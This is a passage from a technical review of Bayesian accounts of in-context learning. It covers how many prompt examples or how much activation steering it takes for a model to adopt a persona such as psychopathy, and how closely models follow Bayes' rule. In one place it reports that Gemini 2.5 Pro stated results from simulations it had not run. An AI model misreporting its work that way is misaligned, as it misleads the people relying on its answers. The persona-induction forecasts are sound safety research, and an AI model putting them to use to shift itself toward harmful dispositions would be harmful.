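Such a count also depends on the chosen language. Hahn and Goyal point out that "biggest city" could be a single operation or a combination of "city" and "population", and their theory doesn't determine which. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) also uses complexity for prediction, weighing a strategy's complexity against its loss.

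*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) comes closer to a real forecast by converting a known prior into a number of examples. The task is to predict an output from d inputs with unknown coefficients, and a description in the prompt gives an estimate of each coefficient with precision c (1 divided by the estimate's variance). If almost nothing else is known about the task, predicting from the description alone gives an expected squared error of d/c. Predicting from t examples without the description gives an error of d/(t − d − 1). The two errors are equal at t = c + d + 1, so with 5 coefficients and a precision of 10, the description should be worth about 16 examples.

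For transformers trained on such tasks, the description was worth 14.3 examples, close to the 16.1 it was worth to an exact Bayesian on the same prompts. Pretrained language models made far less use of very specific descriptions when they answered immediately, but most of them closely matched the Bayesian's error when they could reason first. The calculation successfully predicted how many examples a helpful prior replaces, but forecasting N* requires the number needed to overcome an unhelpful one. Nguyen and colleagues also knew the prior because they had written it into the task.

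GINC offers the nearest equivalent for a disposition that a model acquired in training. The fitted priors were roughly equal for the five concepts, as they should be, and they came closer to equality when the examples were longer. This is a useful check on ρ, but it covers only one small value of L. A stronger test would be to train a model on concepts with very unequal shares of the training data, from one half down to 1 in 1,000. Researchers could estimate d from prompts for the common concepts and calculate the switching points of the rare ones before measuring them. If d were the same for both, a concept with a share of 1 in 1,000 should need about 9/d examples to overtake a default with a share of one half, because their description lengths are about 10 bits and 1 bit.

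## Predicting when a persona takes over

Bigelow and colleagues use a formula in which later examples count for less than earlier ones. It also covers a second way of changing a model's behaviour, activation steering:

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α).

The log-odds are those of the persona against its absence, in natural-log units. N is the number of examples, b is the log-odds without examples or steering, and γ is the evidence from the first example. The discount α lies between 0 and 1 and determines how quickly later examples lose weight. The strength of the steering is m, and a measures how strongly the persona responds to it. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the switching point:

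N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α)).

Without steering and with α = 0, this is the linear forecast L/d in other units.

### Steering as a change of prior

As a language model reads a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the activations of one or more layers. To make a persona's vector, Bigelow and colleagues averaged the model's activations on questions with answers that fit the persona and subtracted the average for the opposite answers. They multiplied the vector by a number m before adding it, so a negative m steers the model away from the persona.

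The term a·m rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that activations are roughly a sum of nearly perpendicular vectors, one for each concept. If a linear classifier can read the log-odds of a persona from the activations, adding m copies of the persona's vector raises those log-odds by a·m, whatever the prompt contains. In Bayes' rule, only the prior odds don't depend on the examples, so Bigelow and colleagues treat steering as a change of prior. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a similar result for a simplified model, in which steering multiplies each token's probability by a factor exponential in the steering strength, so the log-odds between two tokens change linearly with that strength.

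A constant shift could also act on the answers directly. Steering away from a persona would then cap the probability of a fitting answer, as reward-based training can. In the experiments, this probability approached 1 after many examples at every steering strength in the range where steering worked as expected. This favours a change of prior, although a cap would be hard to detect if the persona were very consistent.

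The linear relation holds only for moderate steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, it held for strengths between −3 and 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two forms of nihilism. With much stronger steering, the probability of a fitting answer moved towards 0.5, which is chance, even after very long prompts. A real change of prior would have pushed it towards 0 or 1. In some other models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

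One reason for the breakdown may be that beliefs don't lie along straight lines. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long series of numbers from a normal distribution, and the model learned to predict numbers with the right mean and spread. The activations for different means formed a curve. When the researchers steered in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards one of 700, the model's predictions reached a mean of 500 on the way, but their spread became far too large. Steering along the curve kept the spread much closer to the correct value.

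Steering can also affect related concepts. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B rate the emotions in a story after each sentence. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. A formula that includes only the target concept and its absence can't represent these side effects. Steering towards one persona may likewise change the priors of several others.

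### Where the discount comes from

Bigelow and colleagues' prompts contain only answers that fit the persona, so the persona predicts all N answers correctly and its opposite gets all N wrong. If each wrong answer adds the same amount to the description length, the evidence grows in proportion to N. This is Bayesian updating on independent examples, which corresponds to α = 0.

They add the discount because Anil and colleagues, among others, had found that the loss on the next answer falls as a power law in the number of examples. The form of the discount comes from Wurgaft and colleagues, who developed it for a different purpose and used N for the number of sequences a network has seen in training, not the number of examples in a prompt.

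Wurgaft and colleagues trained small transformers on a fixed set of tasks, such as predicting the next ball drawn from one of many urns. When the number of tasks was moderate, the networks first behaved as if a new urn could have any mixture of balls. With more training, they behaved like a Bayesian that had memorised the training urns and considered only those. Memorising takes more bits but predicts the training data better, so the log-odds in its favour are the evidence from the data minus the extra complexity. Neural network training doesn't make full use of every sequence, whereas an ideal Bayesian would, so the researchers replaced the number of sequences, N, with an effective number, γN^(1−α). They derived this form from the power law that training loss usually follows.

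Their study comes closer than the persona study to a forecast from description length. To estimate the complexity of each strategy, they used four standard compression programs on the code and data needed to run it, and took the shortest result. They then raised each of the two code lengths to a fitted power and used the difference as the initial gap in the formula for N*. With three fitted parameters, the formula predicted how much training a network needs before it starts to memorise. It also predicted that this amount grows faster than the number of tasks. The measured switches mostly agreed with the prediction, but the last two deviated from it. Because the power was fitted, even this forecast didn't come from code lengths alone.

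The same discount is harder to justify for a prompt. A model's weights don't change while it reads examples, so the inefficiency of training is at most an analogy. The formula also conflicts with the power law it is based on. If the log-odds grow as γN^(1−α), the loss on the next fitting answer eventually falls much faster than any power law. With b = −7, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the loss is 0.049 after 100 examples and 0.000002 after 400. A power law with exponent 0.5 would only halve the loss over that range. The discount is probably best treated as a flexible way to describe the curve, with a plausible motivation but no proof.

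A positive α doesn't show that a model underuses its evidence, because it could have several other causes:

- **Repetition.** Many of the 1,000 statements for a persona are probably similar, so the later ones add less, which could also explain a low efficiency coefficient.
- **A ceiling below 1.** The formula assumes that a model which has fully adopted a persona always gives the fitting answer. If the model actually does so 95 per cent of the time, the log-odds of a fitting answer level off at 2.9, and a fit can imitate this with a larger α.
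- **Fading.** A model may give old examples less weight than recent ones. Sarfati and colleagues gave their model 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, followed by numbers with a mean of 700. After 300 new numbers, an observer that weighted all numbers equally would still predict a mean of about 392, but the model had settled on the new mean before then.

These explanations lead to different predictions for other prompts. For instance, more varied examples would make the switch happen earlier if repetition is the cause, but would make little difference if the cause is fading.

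### What the discount does to the switching point

Suppose b = −7, γ = 1 and there is no steering. Log-odds of −7 correspond to a probability of about 1 in 1,100, or a description length of 10.1 bits, close to the earlier worked example. With α = 0, each example adds 1 and the persona takes over after 7 examples. With α = 0.5, the evidence after N examples is the square root of N, so the persona takes over after 49. The first example still adds 1, but the second adds only 0.41 and the 49th 0.07.

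The discount also makes N* more sensitive to the initial gap. If b is −14 instead of −7, N* doubles from 7 to 14 without a discount, but with α = 0.5 it quadruples from 49 to 196. In general, doubling the gap multiplies N* by 2^(1/(1−α)). The table shows how many examples are needed to close different gaps when γ = 1. Gaps of 5 and 9 could result from steering that shifts the initial log-odds of −7 by 2 in either direction.

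| Discount α | Gap of 5 | Gap of 7 | Gap of 9 | Gap of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 14 |
| 0.25 | 9 | 14 | 19 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 49 | 81 | 196 |
| 0.6 | 56 | 130 | 243 | 734 |

A low prior also protects against a persona more than the linear forecast predicts. Overcoming a prior a thousand times lower takes about 144 more examples at α = 0.5, compared with 7 at α = 0. Evidence per example also matters more, since halving γ has the same effect as doubling the gap.

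A forecast therefore needs an accurate value of α, which is hard to estimate from short prompts. With a gap of 7, the switch comes after 26 examples if α is 0.4 and after 130 if it is 0.6. Yet after 8 examples, the probability of a fitting answer is about 0.03 if α is 0.4 and 0.01 if it is 0.6. We would need precise measurements to tell these apart, and in practice we would also have to estimate b and γ from the same data.

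### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on the five persona sets described earlier, with Llama 3.1 8B as their main model. For each persona, they combined 25 different example counts, from 0 to 128, with 29 steering strengths, and fitted the four parameters a, b, γ and α to the resulting 725 average probabilities. They gave less weight to the many long prompts on which the model had already adopted the persona, because these would otherwise have dominated the fit.

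The predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98, averaged over the five personas. For the switching points, the correlation was 0.97. The appendix repeats the analysis for two other models of similar size. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the correlations were 0.98 for behaviour and 0.91 for switching points, and in Gemma 2 9B both were 0.97.

The formula can also explain differences between personas. In Llama 3.1 8B, narcissism switched later than the other personas and responded less to moderate steering. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model gets a weaker signal for this persona, which would reduce the effect of both examples and steering. If so, narcissism could switch late without having a low prior.

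They also tried personas that the model finds probable from the start, such as an interest in science. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, and some curves rose more sharply or levelled off earlier. In a task without personas, the researchers swapped the meanings of the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" and had the model use them to label financial news. The model needed considerably more examples to adopt the new labels than to adopt a persona, but the formula still fitted well, with a correlation of 0.96. This is consistent with an unfamiliar rule having a longer description than a familiar character, but the researchers didn't measure either description length independently.

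### What the test held out

The correlations above are for data left out of the fit, but the researchers divided the data by steering strength, not by number of examples, so they did not test whether the formula can forecast the effect of adding more examples. They split the 29 strengths into ten groups of neighbouring values, nine of three and one of two, and predicted each group with a formula fitted to the other nine groups. If a group contained strengths of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the fit still included the complete curves for 0.2 and 0.6, up to 128 examples.

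This is a good test of whether the effects of steering and examples are additive. If steering had changed the shape of the curves instead of shifting their log-odds, the predictions for the steering strengths left out of the fit would have been worse. It doesn't test whether one can predict the effect of many examples from the effect of a few, because every fit included long prompts. One could test that by fitting the formula to prompts of up to 8 examples and predicting where the switch occurs.

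The test also doesn't involve a description length. Bigelow and colleagues fitted b and γ to the measured curves rather than deriving them from a code or the training data. The value of b doesn't translate directly into a description length, because the default's own fitting answers also affect it.

Correlation is a weak test for switching points as well, because it would still be 1 if every predicted N* were twice the measured one. Judging whether a prompt with 40 examples is safe requires knowing the typical error in N*, not just the right ranking.

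Finally, the formula describes averages over 100 random sequences of examples. Bigelow and colleagues report that it fits these averages better than it fits the raw data, and they compare this with findings that groups of people can behave optimally when individuals don't. Averaging can hide sudden switches. If half of the prompts switched abruptly after 10 examples and the other half after 60, the average would stay at 0.5 in between, although no single prompt would ever be near 0.5. A larger α would help the formula fit such a gradual average. The predicted N* is therefore the point where the average crosses one half, and a particular prompt may switch much earlier or later.

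The variation is probably greater outside these experiments. *Stories in Space* notes that the amount of evidence varies enormously between passages of free text, which makes the learning curve hard to model directly. A single γ works best when all the examples have the same format.

### Larger models

Llama 3.1 70B was the largest model that Bigelow and colleagues tested. The formula predicted its behaviour at held-out steering strengths with a correlation of 0.98, the same as for the 8B model. The 70B model began to match the personas after only a few examples, whereas the smaller models often needed more.

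A smaller initial gap or more evidence per example could explain the earlier switch. If larger models mainly extract more evidence, a persona with the same prior would take over sooner in a more capable model. The comparison covers only one pair of models from the same family, so it can't establish a trend. All four models with fitted curves date from 2024, and it is unclear whether the formula holds for the much more capable models that companies deploy now.

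### Reading the persona from activations

In these results, a model's belief in a persona is inferred from its answers. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) looked for that belief in the activations instead.

They began with small transformers trained on sequences from a few known sources, such as three biased dice. For each source, they averaged the activations after long sequences and subtracted the overall average to get a task vector. After shorter sequences, the activations were close to a weighted average of the task vectors, and the weights closely followed the exact Bayesian posterior. When they replaced these mixing weights with random ones, the networks' predictions moved towards those of the corresponding mixture of sources. For the dice, the KL divergence from that mixture's predictions fell from 0.11 to 0.03,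 so the mixing weights influence the predictions in these networks.

They applied the same method to Llama 3.1 8B, using persona statements from the collection Bigelow and colleagues used. Each prompt listed statements by one persona and ended with a line introducing another statement. The table shows the weight on psychopathy when all the statements came from that persona, with agreeableness and an interest in science as the alternatives. The last column is the share of the variation in activations that the three persona vectors explain.

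| Statements | Weight on psychopathy | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 16 | 0.60 | 16% |
| 64 | 0.73 | 33% |
| 128 | 0.95 | 72% |

The curve looks like a posterior that approaches certainty partly because the method largely fixes both ends. Without any statements, the prompts for the three personas are identical, so each weight has to be one third. The persona vectors are averages over prompts with 128 statements, so a new prompt of that length should end up close to the right one. The values in between are more informative. If we treat the weight as a probability, the log-odds rise by 1.1 over the first 16 statements, by 0.6 over the next 48 and by almost 2 over the last 64. The evidence per statement therefore falls and then rises, which doesn't fit a constant discount. However, the weights are not strictly probabilities, since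 one of the other weights drops to −0.02.

Yan and colleagues also used the Yes/No format, with five personas, so they could compare activations with answers. The weight on the right persona rose from 0.20 to about 0.7 in Llama 3.1 8B. Across the different numbers of examples, its correlation with the log-odds of a fitting answer was 0.92, and in Qwen 2.5 7B it was 0.97. This is some evidence that the log-odds reflect a belief the model represents internally, but not strong evidence, because any two quantities that rise steadily with the number of examples will be correlated. The researchers describe their results for pretrained models as observational and have not yet tested whether changing the persona weights changes the answers.

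They suggest that the weight stays lower in this format because Yes and No answers differ in how informative they are. If only one of five personas would agree with a statement, a Yes identifies that persona and provides log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, while a No only rules it out and provides 0.3 bits. Bigelow and colleagues' formula counts both answers equally, so if this explanation is right, γ is an average over two very unequal kinds of example, and a prompt with only Yes answers might cause the switch much sooner.

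In another test, Yan and colleagues mixed statements about psychopathy with statements about an interest in science, for a total of 32. The weight on psychopathy rose almost in a straight line with its share of the statements. A Bayesian choosing between two distinct personas would switch sharply around one half. If each statement carried half a bit of evidence, 24 statements against 8 would give odds of 256 to 1. The straight line could mean that each statement carries very little evidence, that the model represents the personas as differing by degree, or that the activations simply average the statements. In the last two cases, the weight would measure the mix of statements in the prompt, and it could rise steadily without any point at which one persona takes over.

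## Where language models depart from Bayes' rule

A Bayesian formula can fit a persona curve well, but so can formulas without a prior. A stricter test of the theory is whether the model has the properties that any Bayesian must have, whatever its prior. Researchers have mostly tested two of these, exchangeability and the martingale property.

### Two tosses of a coin

A predictor is exchangeable if it gives a series of results the same probability in any order. The martingale property is the requirement that a Bayesian's expected future prediction equal its present one. For every k ≥ 1,

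P(x_{n+1} = x | x₁, …, x_n) = P(x_{n+k} = x | x₁, …, x_n).

The left side is the prediction for the next result. The right side is the prediction for a later result, averaged over everything that may happen in between, using the probabilities the predictor assigns.

Suppose a predictor gives the first toss of an unknown coin a 0.5 probability of heads. For the second toss, it gives heads 2/3 if the first landed heads and 1/3 if it landed tails. Its average prediction for the second toss is 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.5, the same as for the first. Another predictor also starts at 0.5 but moves to 0.8 after heads and 0.4 after tails, so its average prediction for the second toss is 0.6. This violates the martingale property, which requires the average to stay at 0.5. Before any tosses, there is no evidence that heads is more likely on the second toss than on the first.

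The second predictor isn't exchangeable either. It gives heads then tails a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and tails then heads a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. With two tosses the conditions are equivalent, and the difference of 0.10 equals the drift from 0.5 to 0.6.

For longer series, exchangeability is a stronger condition than the martingale property. A predictor might, for example, start with a 0.5 probability of heads and move 30 per cent of the way towards each new result. Its probability of heads becomes 0.65 after heads and 0.35 after tails, which average to 0.5. The same balance holds at every later step, so the predictor satisfies the martingale property. But it is not exchangeable, because it gives more weight to recent results. Its probability of heads is 0.455 after heads then tails, and 0.545 after tails then heads.

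Bruno de Finetti proved that a predictor that is exchangeable for series of any length acts like a Bayesian who treats the results as independent draws from one fixed but unknown source. The forecast N* = L/d also assumes that the examples in a prompt are independent draws from one fixed source. A Bayesian who thinks the source may change need not satisfy either condition, so a violation may be evidence against the assumption of a fixed source rather than against Bayes' rule.

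### The first direct test

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) reports the first direct test of the martingale property in language models. Its motivating example is a drug trial in which 50 of 100 patients have finished and a language model fills in the results of the others. On average, the model's prediction for patient 51 shouldn't change if it first generates results for some of the later patients, because a change would mean the model had learned something from data it invented.

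The researchers tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4 on coin tosses, numbers from a normal distribution, and short texts about whether a patient had a certain symptom and disease. Each model continued a series many times. The researchers checked whether the average generated value drifted, and whether each value was related as strongly to the next one as to later ones. They compared the results with the range expected of a Bayesian reference model.

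After 50 real tosses, most continuations of 25 tosses stayed within this range, although GPT-4's fell outside it for two of the three coins. Continuations of 100 tosses fell outside it more often. With numbers from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated in the main experiment. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated on the medical texts. Falck and colleagues concluded that their evidence falsifies the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

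They also measured how quickly uncertainty shrinks. They estimated the bias of a fair coin from each continuation and recorded how much the estimates varied. For a Bayesian, the variance falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of tosses in the prompt. Uncertainty shrank more slowly than this in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few tosses. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral 7B came closer to the Bayesian rate.

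This second result matters more for N*. If a model treated each example as half an example, N* would double, but a constant efficiency coefficient like that of Arora and colleagues would correct for it. With a slower rate, the model loses more efficiency as the prompt gets longer. Evidence then grows sub-linearly with the number of examples, so a linear forecast puts the switch too early, by a margin that grows with the number of examples needed.

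The drift itself is less directly relevant, because a forecast of N* concerns examples that someone else has written. Long continuations also give a model many chances to go wrong. If it had a 1 per cent chance of losing track of the task at each toss, this would happen in 22 per cent of continuations with 25 tosses and 63 per cent of those with 100. For this reason, Falck and colleagues relied mainly on short ones. (A later section discusses what drift means for a model that reads its own output over a long deployment.)

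Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a more ordinary task in *From Drift to Coherence*, in which Llama 3.1 8B answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its earlier answers still in the prompt. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. The early drift was much smaller if the prompt already contained five answers that the model had given independently. As Kim and colleagues note, a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it. Their result is another reason to distrust a starting probability measured without any examples, since the model's predictions may settle only once the prompt contains a few answers in the required format.

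### Recent examples count for more

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reached a more favourable conclusion, attributing most of the models' errors to poor priors rather than faulty updating. All the models they tested initially preferred heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt hardly helped the pretrained models, which generally continued to give heads a probability of 60 to 80 per cent. Three example tosses improved the predictions considerably, though even 100 did not make them exact.

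They then gave the models 100 tosses, the first 50 from a coin that lands heads 75 per cent of the time and the rest from one that does so 25 per cent of the time. A Bayesian who assumed a single coin would weight all the tosses equally. The models' predictions were closer to a formula in which each new toss multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence by a factor γ, which is less than 1. In a long series, the weights add up to about 1/(1 − γ), which can serve as a measure of memory.

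| Model | γ, pretrained | Memory in tosses | γ, post-trained | Memory in tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 11.2 |

A memory of two tosses is a large departure from equal weighting, though Gupta and colleagues describe it as a slight discount. They also suggest that post-training generally shortens the memory, but it did so in only two of these three models.

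A predictor that follows this formula satisfies the martingale property for any γ, just like the one that moves 30 per cent of the way towards each result. The two checks for drift in Falck and colleagues' study would therefore miss it. The two studies reach different conclusions partly because they test different things.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found the same preference for recent evidence in text classification. They gave Llama and Falcon models examples with normal labels followed by an equal number with swapped labels, such as "negative" for a positive film review. Other prompts put the swapped labels first or alternated between the two. After equal numbers of both, a learner that weighted all examples equally would make the same predictions whatever their order. The models favoured whichever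 rule the more recent examples followed.

In another experiment, Kossen and colleagues swapped all the labels. The models learned the new rule well enough to beat chance, but even with the longest prompts that fit in their context windows, their predictions remained less certain than with normal labels. Because the learning curves had levelled off, Kossen and colleagues concluded that examples can't fully overcome a preference from pretraining. This contradicts the simple forecast, in which enough evidence overcomes any prior above zero.

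Fading evidence could explain the plateau. If each new example multiplies the weight of the earlier ones by γ, then N fitting examples provide

d (1 − γ^N) / (1 − γ)

bits of evidence, which never exceeds d/(1 − γ). If the initial gap is larger than this, the target disposition never takes over. But the formula that Gupta and colleagues fitted also lets the prior fade, which makes the switch come sooner. The table shows both cases for the worked example, with a prior of 1 in 1,000 and 1.58 bits per fitting answer.

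| γ | Switching point if the prior stays | Switching point if the prior fades |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.88 | 11 | 5 |
| 0.80 | never | 4 |
| 0.47 | never | 2 |

The coin experiment can't show which case applies, because the prior has little influence on a series of 100 tosses. A lasting prior seems more plausible, since the weights that produce the default are the same for every prediction, and it would also account for the plateau. But the values of γ for coins can't simply be applied to personas, because Bigelow and colleagues' persona curves for Llama 3.1 8B kept rising over far more examples than a memory of two examples would allow.

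Favouring recent evidence can be reasonable. The coin in the experiment changed halfway through, and a Bayesian who allowed for changes would also have discounted the earlier tosses. Ordinary text changes topic and speaker too. But if a model discounts some examples, a forecast of N* that counts them all equally will be wrong, whether or not the discounting is justified.

### The same examples in another order

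If an example's weight depends on its position, the same examples can have different effects in different orders. Suppose a prompt in the worked example contains nine fitting answers and one misfit. An exact Bayesian gives the target a posterior of 0.74 in any order. With a γ of 0.88 and a prior that is not discounted, the posterior is 0.22 if the misfit comes first and 0.03 if it comes last.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that a model with such order effects cannot be exactly Bayesian. They argue that the effects matter for prediction only to the extent that they lengthen the code. If the data follow the Bayesian predictor's own distribution, the expected extra length is a sum of KL divergences, as in the earlier bound for mixtures, in this case between the Bayesian predictor's predictions and the model's.

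They then separate this cost into two parts. For any set of examples, the average KL divergence over different orders equals

KL(Bayes ‖ average prediction) + J.

The average prediction is the mean of the model's probabilities over all the orders. J is the average number of extra bits from using a single order instead of the average prediction, and it is never negative. If the Bayesian gives heads 0.7 and the model gives 0.6 in one order and 0.8 in the other, the average prediction equals the Bayesian's. Using a single order adds 0.036 bits on average, so J is 0.036.

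In Chlon and colleagues' tests, the total departure from Bayes' rule was small. After 256 tosses of a coin, the KL divergence was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.011 for the 14B version. With four possible symbols instead of heads and tails, it was 0.039 and 0.022. To avoid infinite values, they mixed 1 per cent of a uniform distribution into these predictions. After so many observations, however, a predictor that copied past frequencies would do almost as well as a Bayesian, so the comparison after four observations in the four-symbol test is more informative. Averaged over different orders of the observations, the 7B model's predictions were 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian's than to the observed frequencies.

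The researchers traced the order effects to the positional encoding, which marks each token's position in a transformer. Small transformers they trained without it gave the same prediction for every order, to within rounding error. In Qwen2.5 7B, restarting the position numbers at each example reduced the variance between orders about 21-fold on the coin task, but the change also ruined performance on a task in which the first example had a special role. Order effects are therefore sometimes useful.

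On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, order also mattered little. The probability of the correct answer had an average standard deviation of 0.016 across orders. Of the 359 questions that Qwen2.5 7B got wrong when its predictions were averaged over 16 orders, it got 319 wrong in every order.

This is a good defence of the Bayesian account as an approximation, but it gives less support to a forecast of N*. A KL divergence measured after 256 tosses wouldn't show whether a model had switched after 7 examples or 12, because the model's predictions would have settled long before then. In the four-symbol task, even the averaged prediction of the 7B model differed from the Bayesian prediction by 0.116 bits after four observations, compared with 0.005 after 256. A forecast of 7 or 9 examples concerns the early stage, where the approximation is worse. The coin results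 also provide little evidence about rare dispositions, which a model can predict badly without much effect on its average loss.

A small average KL divergence also allows large differences between individual prompts. Chlon and colleagues prove that the average squared difference between the predictions in two random orders is at most twice the average KL divergence in natural-log units. For a coin and an average divergence of 0.020 bits, this bound allows a typical difference of up to 0.17 in the probability of heads. The actual differences may be smaller, but the average divergence alone can't show that.

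Order effects widen the spread of N* around its average. If they raise or lower the log-odds by 2 bits near the switch, a forecast of 9 sampled answers becomes a range from 7 to 11. The range is wider when later examples add less evidence. The average may be enough for someone predicting how a model will behave across thousands of conversations. But someone who has to keep almost every conversation below the switching point needs to know how early the earliest switches occur, which can't be worked out just from knowing that the model is Bayesian on average.

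### Context that should make no difference

A prompt usually contains more than examples, and text with no bearing on a question can still change the answer. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, tested this with 360 sentences that mention two people, such as a mechanic and a customer. The model had to fill in "he" or "she" for one of them, although nothing in the sentence indicated that person's gender. In some prompts, an earlier sentence used a pronoun for the other person.

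Mentioning another person's pronoun earlier in the text strongly affected the answers of all five models, which had up to about 20 billion parameters. Four models' answers initially correlated with cultural stereotypes about the role of the person in question. Adding the other person's pronoun removed this correlation in almost every case, and in most models that pronoun became the best predictor of the answer. Adding unrelated sentences without pronouns generally had a smaller effect.

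If stories in the training data often feature people of the same gender together, a Bayesian would treat the pronoun as weak evidence. Kumar and colleagues call it uninformative, but they do so on linguistic grounds and had no human comparison group. Whatever causes the effect, someone who writes down only the examples would not expect it.

If each example adds d bits of evidence, a sentence in the system prompt that raises the initial log-odds of the target by s bits makes the switch come s/d examples sooner. At 1.15 bits per example, a shift of 2 bits brings the switch forward by fewer than two examples. If evidence grows sub-linearly with the number of examples, a similar shift can bring it forward by many more, as with steering.

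Kumar and colleagues found that we often can't correct for the shift by measuring it once, because it isn't always the same. In 19 to 52 per cent of sentence pairs, depending on the model, the bias still depended on context after they had accounted for context's overall effect on each answer. They conclude that in these cases context does more than shift a fixed bias. If the same holds for personas, a starting point measured in a bare prompt may not apply to a deployed assistant with a long system prompt and a conversation history. Nobody seems to have measured this for the persona curves.

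### Stated and implicit beliefs

The experiments with coins and pronouns infer a model's implicit beliefs from the probabilities it gives to its answers. A stated belief is the probability a model reports when asked. A forecast of N* concerns implicit beliefs, because a persona can take over without the model stating how probable that persona is.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a medical decision about the same patient. The decisions provided information about the true diagnosis beyond what the stated probabilities provided, so the models used information that their stated probabilities left out. The discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

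An implicit belief can also change without any visible contradiction. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes this kind of change from contradictory answers in a game where the model secretly chooses an object and answers yes/no questions about it. If the model switches from "wolf" to "dog" after confirming only that the object is an animal with four legs, the switch won't be visible in the transcript because all the answers are still consistent.

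Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, give the most detailed results on stated beliefs. They first tested whether models' probabilities for future events were consistent, for example whether the probabilities of all possible outcomes added up to 1. If a model's probabilities are inconsistent, a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets on which it is certain to lose. When the researchers asked for each probability in a separate conversation, more than half of the 30 scenarios were inconsistent for almost every model and type of error. When they asked for all the probabilities in one conversation, only 10 per cent of scenarios were inconsistent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only one scenario was for Gemma 4 31B.

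Models then had to calculate the posterior probabilities of eight invented classes of protein from the prior probabilities, the probability of each experimental result for each class, and a series of results. When they answered immediately, their posteriors were far from correct. With reasoning, the newer models came very close, and the remaining mistakes were mostly arithmetic errors. A harder version had no exact formula for the posterior and required simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for simulation but reported results from simulations it had not run. Once it could execute code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct posterior.

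These results show that current models can calculate with Bayes' rule, but they don't show that examples shift a model's own dispositions according to that rule. In the protein task, the model receives the prior and the likelihoods and calculates a posterior. In a persona experiment, the model gets no such numbers and answers Yes or No immediately. Nor does predicting like a Bayesian show that a model can state a correct posterior. The Qwen models predicted coin tosses almost like a Bayesian without any reasoning, while the models in the protein task couldn't state a correct posterior without it. The tasks and models differ, but the contrast is a reason not to use one kind of belief as a test of the other. It is also unclear how reasoning affects N*, since a model that thinks before answering may notice the pattern in the examples and either follow it sooner or refuse to follow it.

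Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that language models' internal updating is not Bayesian in general. They recommend a separate controller that keeps explicit probabilities and decides which models and tools to use. Because the controller's priors and likelihoods would be known, one could calculate how many observations it would take to switch its beliefs. The dispositions of the language models it controls would be no easier to forecast.

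Training can bring a model's implicit beliefs closer to Bayes' rule. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, studied versions of Gemma 2 9B that recommend one of three flights after seeing a user's earlier choices. One version had learned from the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian, which are sometimes wrong because the evidence is limited, and another from the user's true choices. On new users, the version trained on the ideal Bayesian's recommendations agreed with the ideal Bayesian 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the other version. Changing the order of the earlier choices had no significant effect on either version, which suggests that suitable training can make order effects negligible, at least with five rounds of evidence.

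Tsvilodub and colleagues could also read beliefs about the user's preferences from both versions' activations, but the Bayesian-trained version used those beliefs more. When they replaced part of the activations with those for a different preference, its recommendations largely changed as the new belief implied, with a balanced accuracy of 0.77. The other version reached only 0.52, close to chance. When they calculated recommendations directly from the beliefs they had read, agreement with the ideal Bayesian rose by 9 percentage points for the other version and by only 2 for the Bayesian-trained one. A posterior read from a model's activations can therefore be fairly accurate without determining the model's behaviour, and it would help to forecast a change of persona only if the model uses it.

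## When narrow examples shift broad dispositions

In the persona experiments, the examples and the test questions came from the same set of statements. But a series of examples usually fits several dispositions, which can imply entirely different behaviour outside the examples. A prompt full of bad medical advice fits both an assistant that is careless about medicine and one that wants to do harm in general. The model's answers to questions about money or history depend on which of the two it infers.

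### A persona or a list of exceptions

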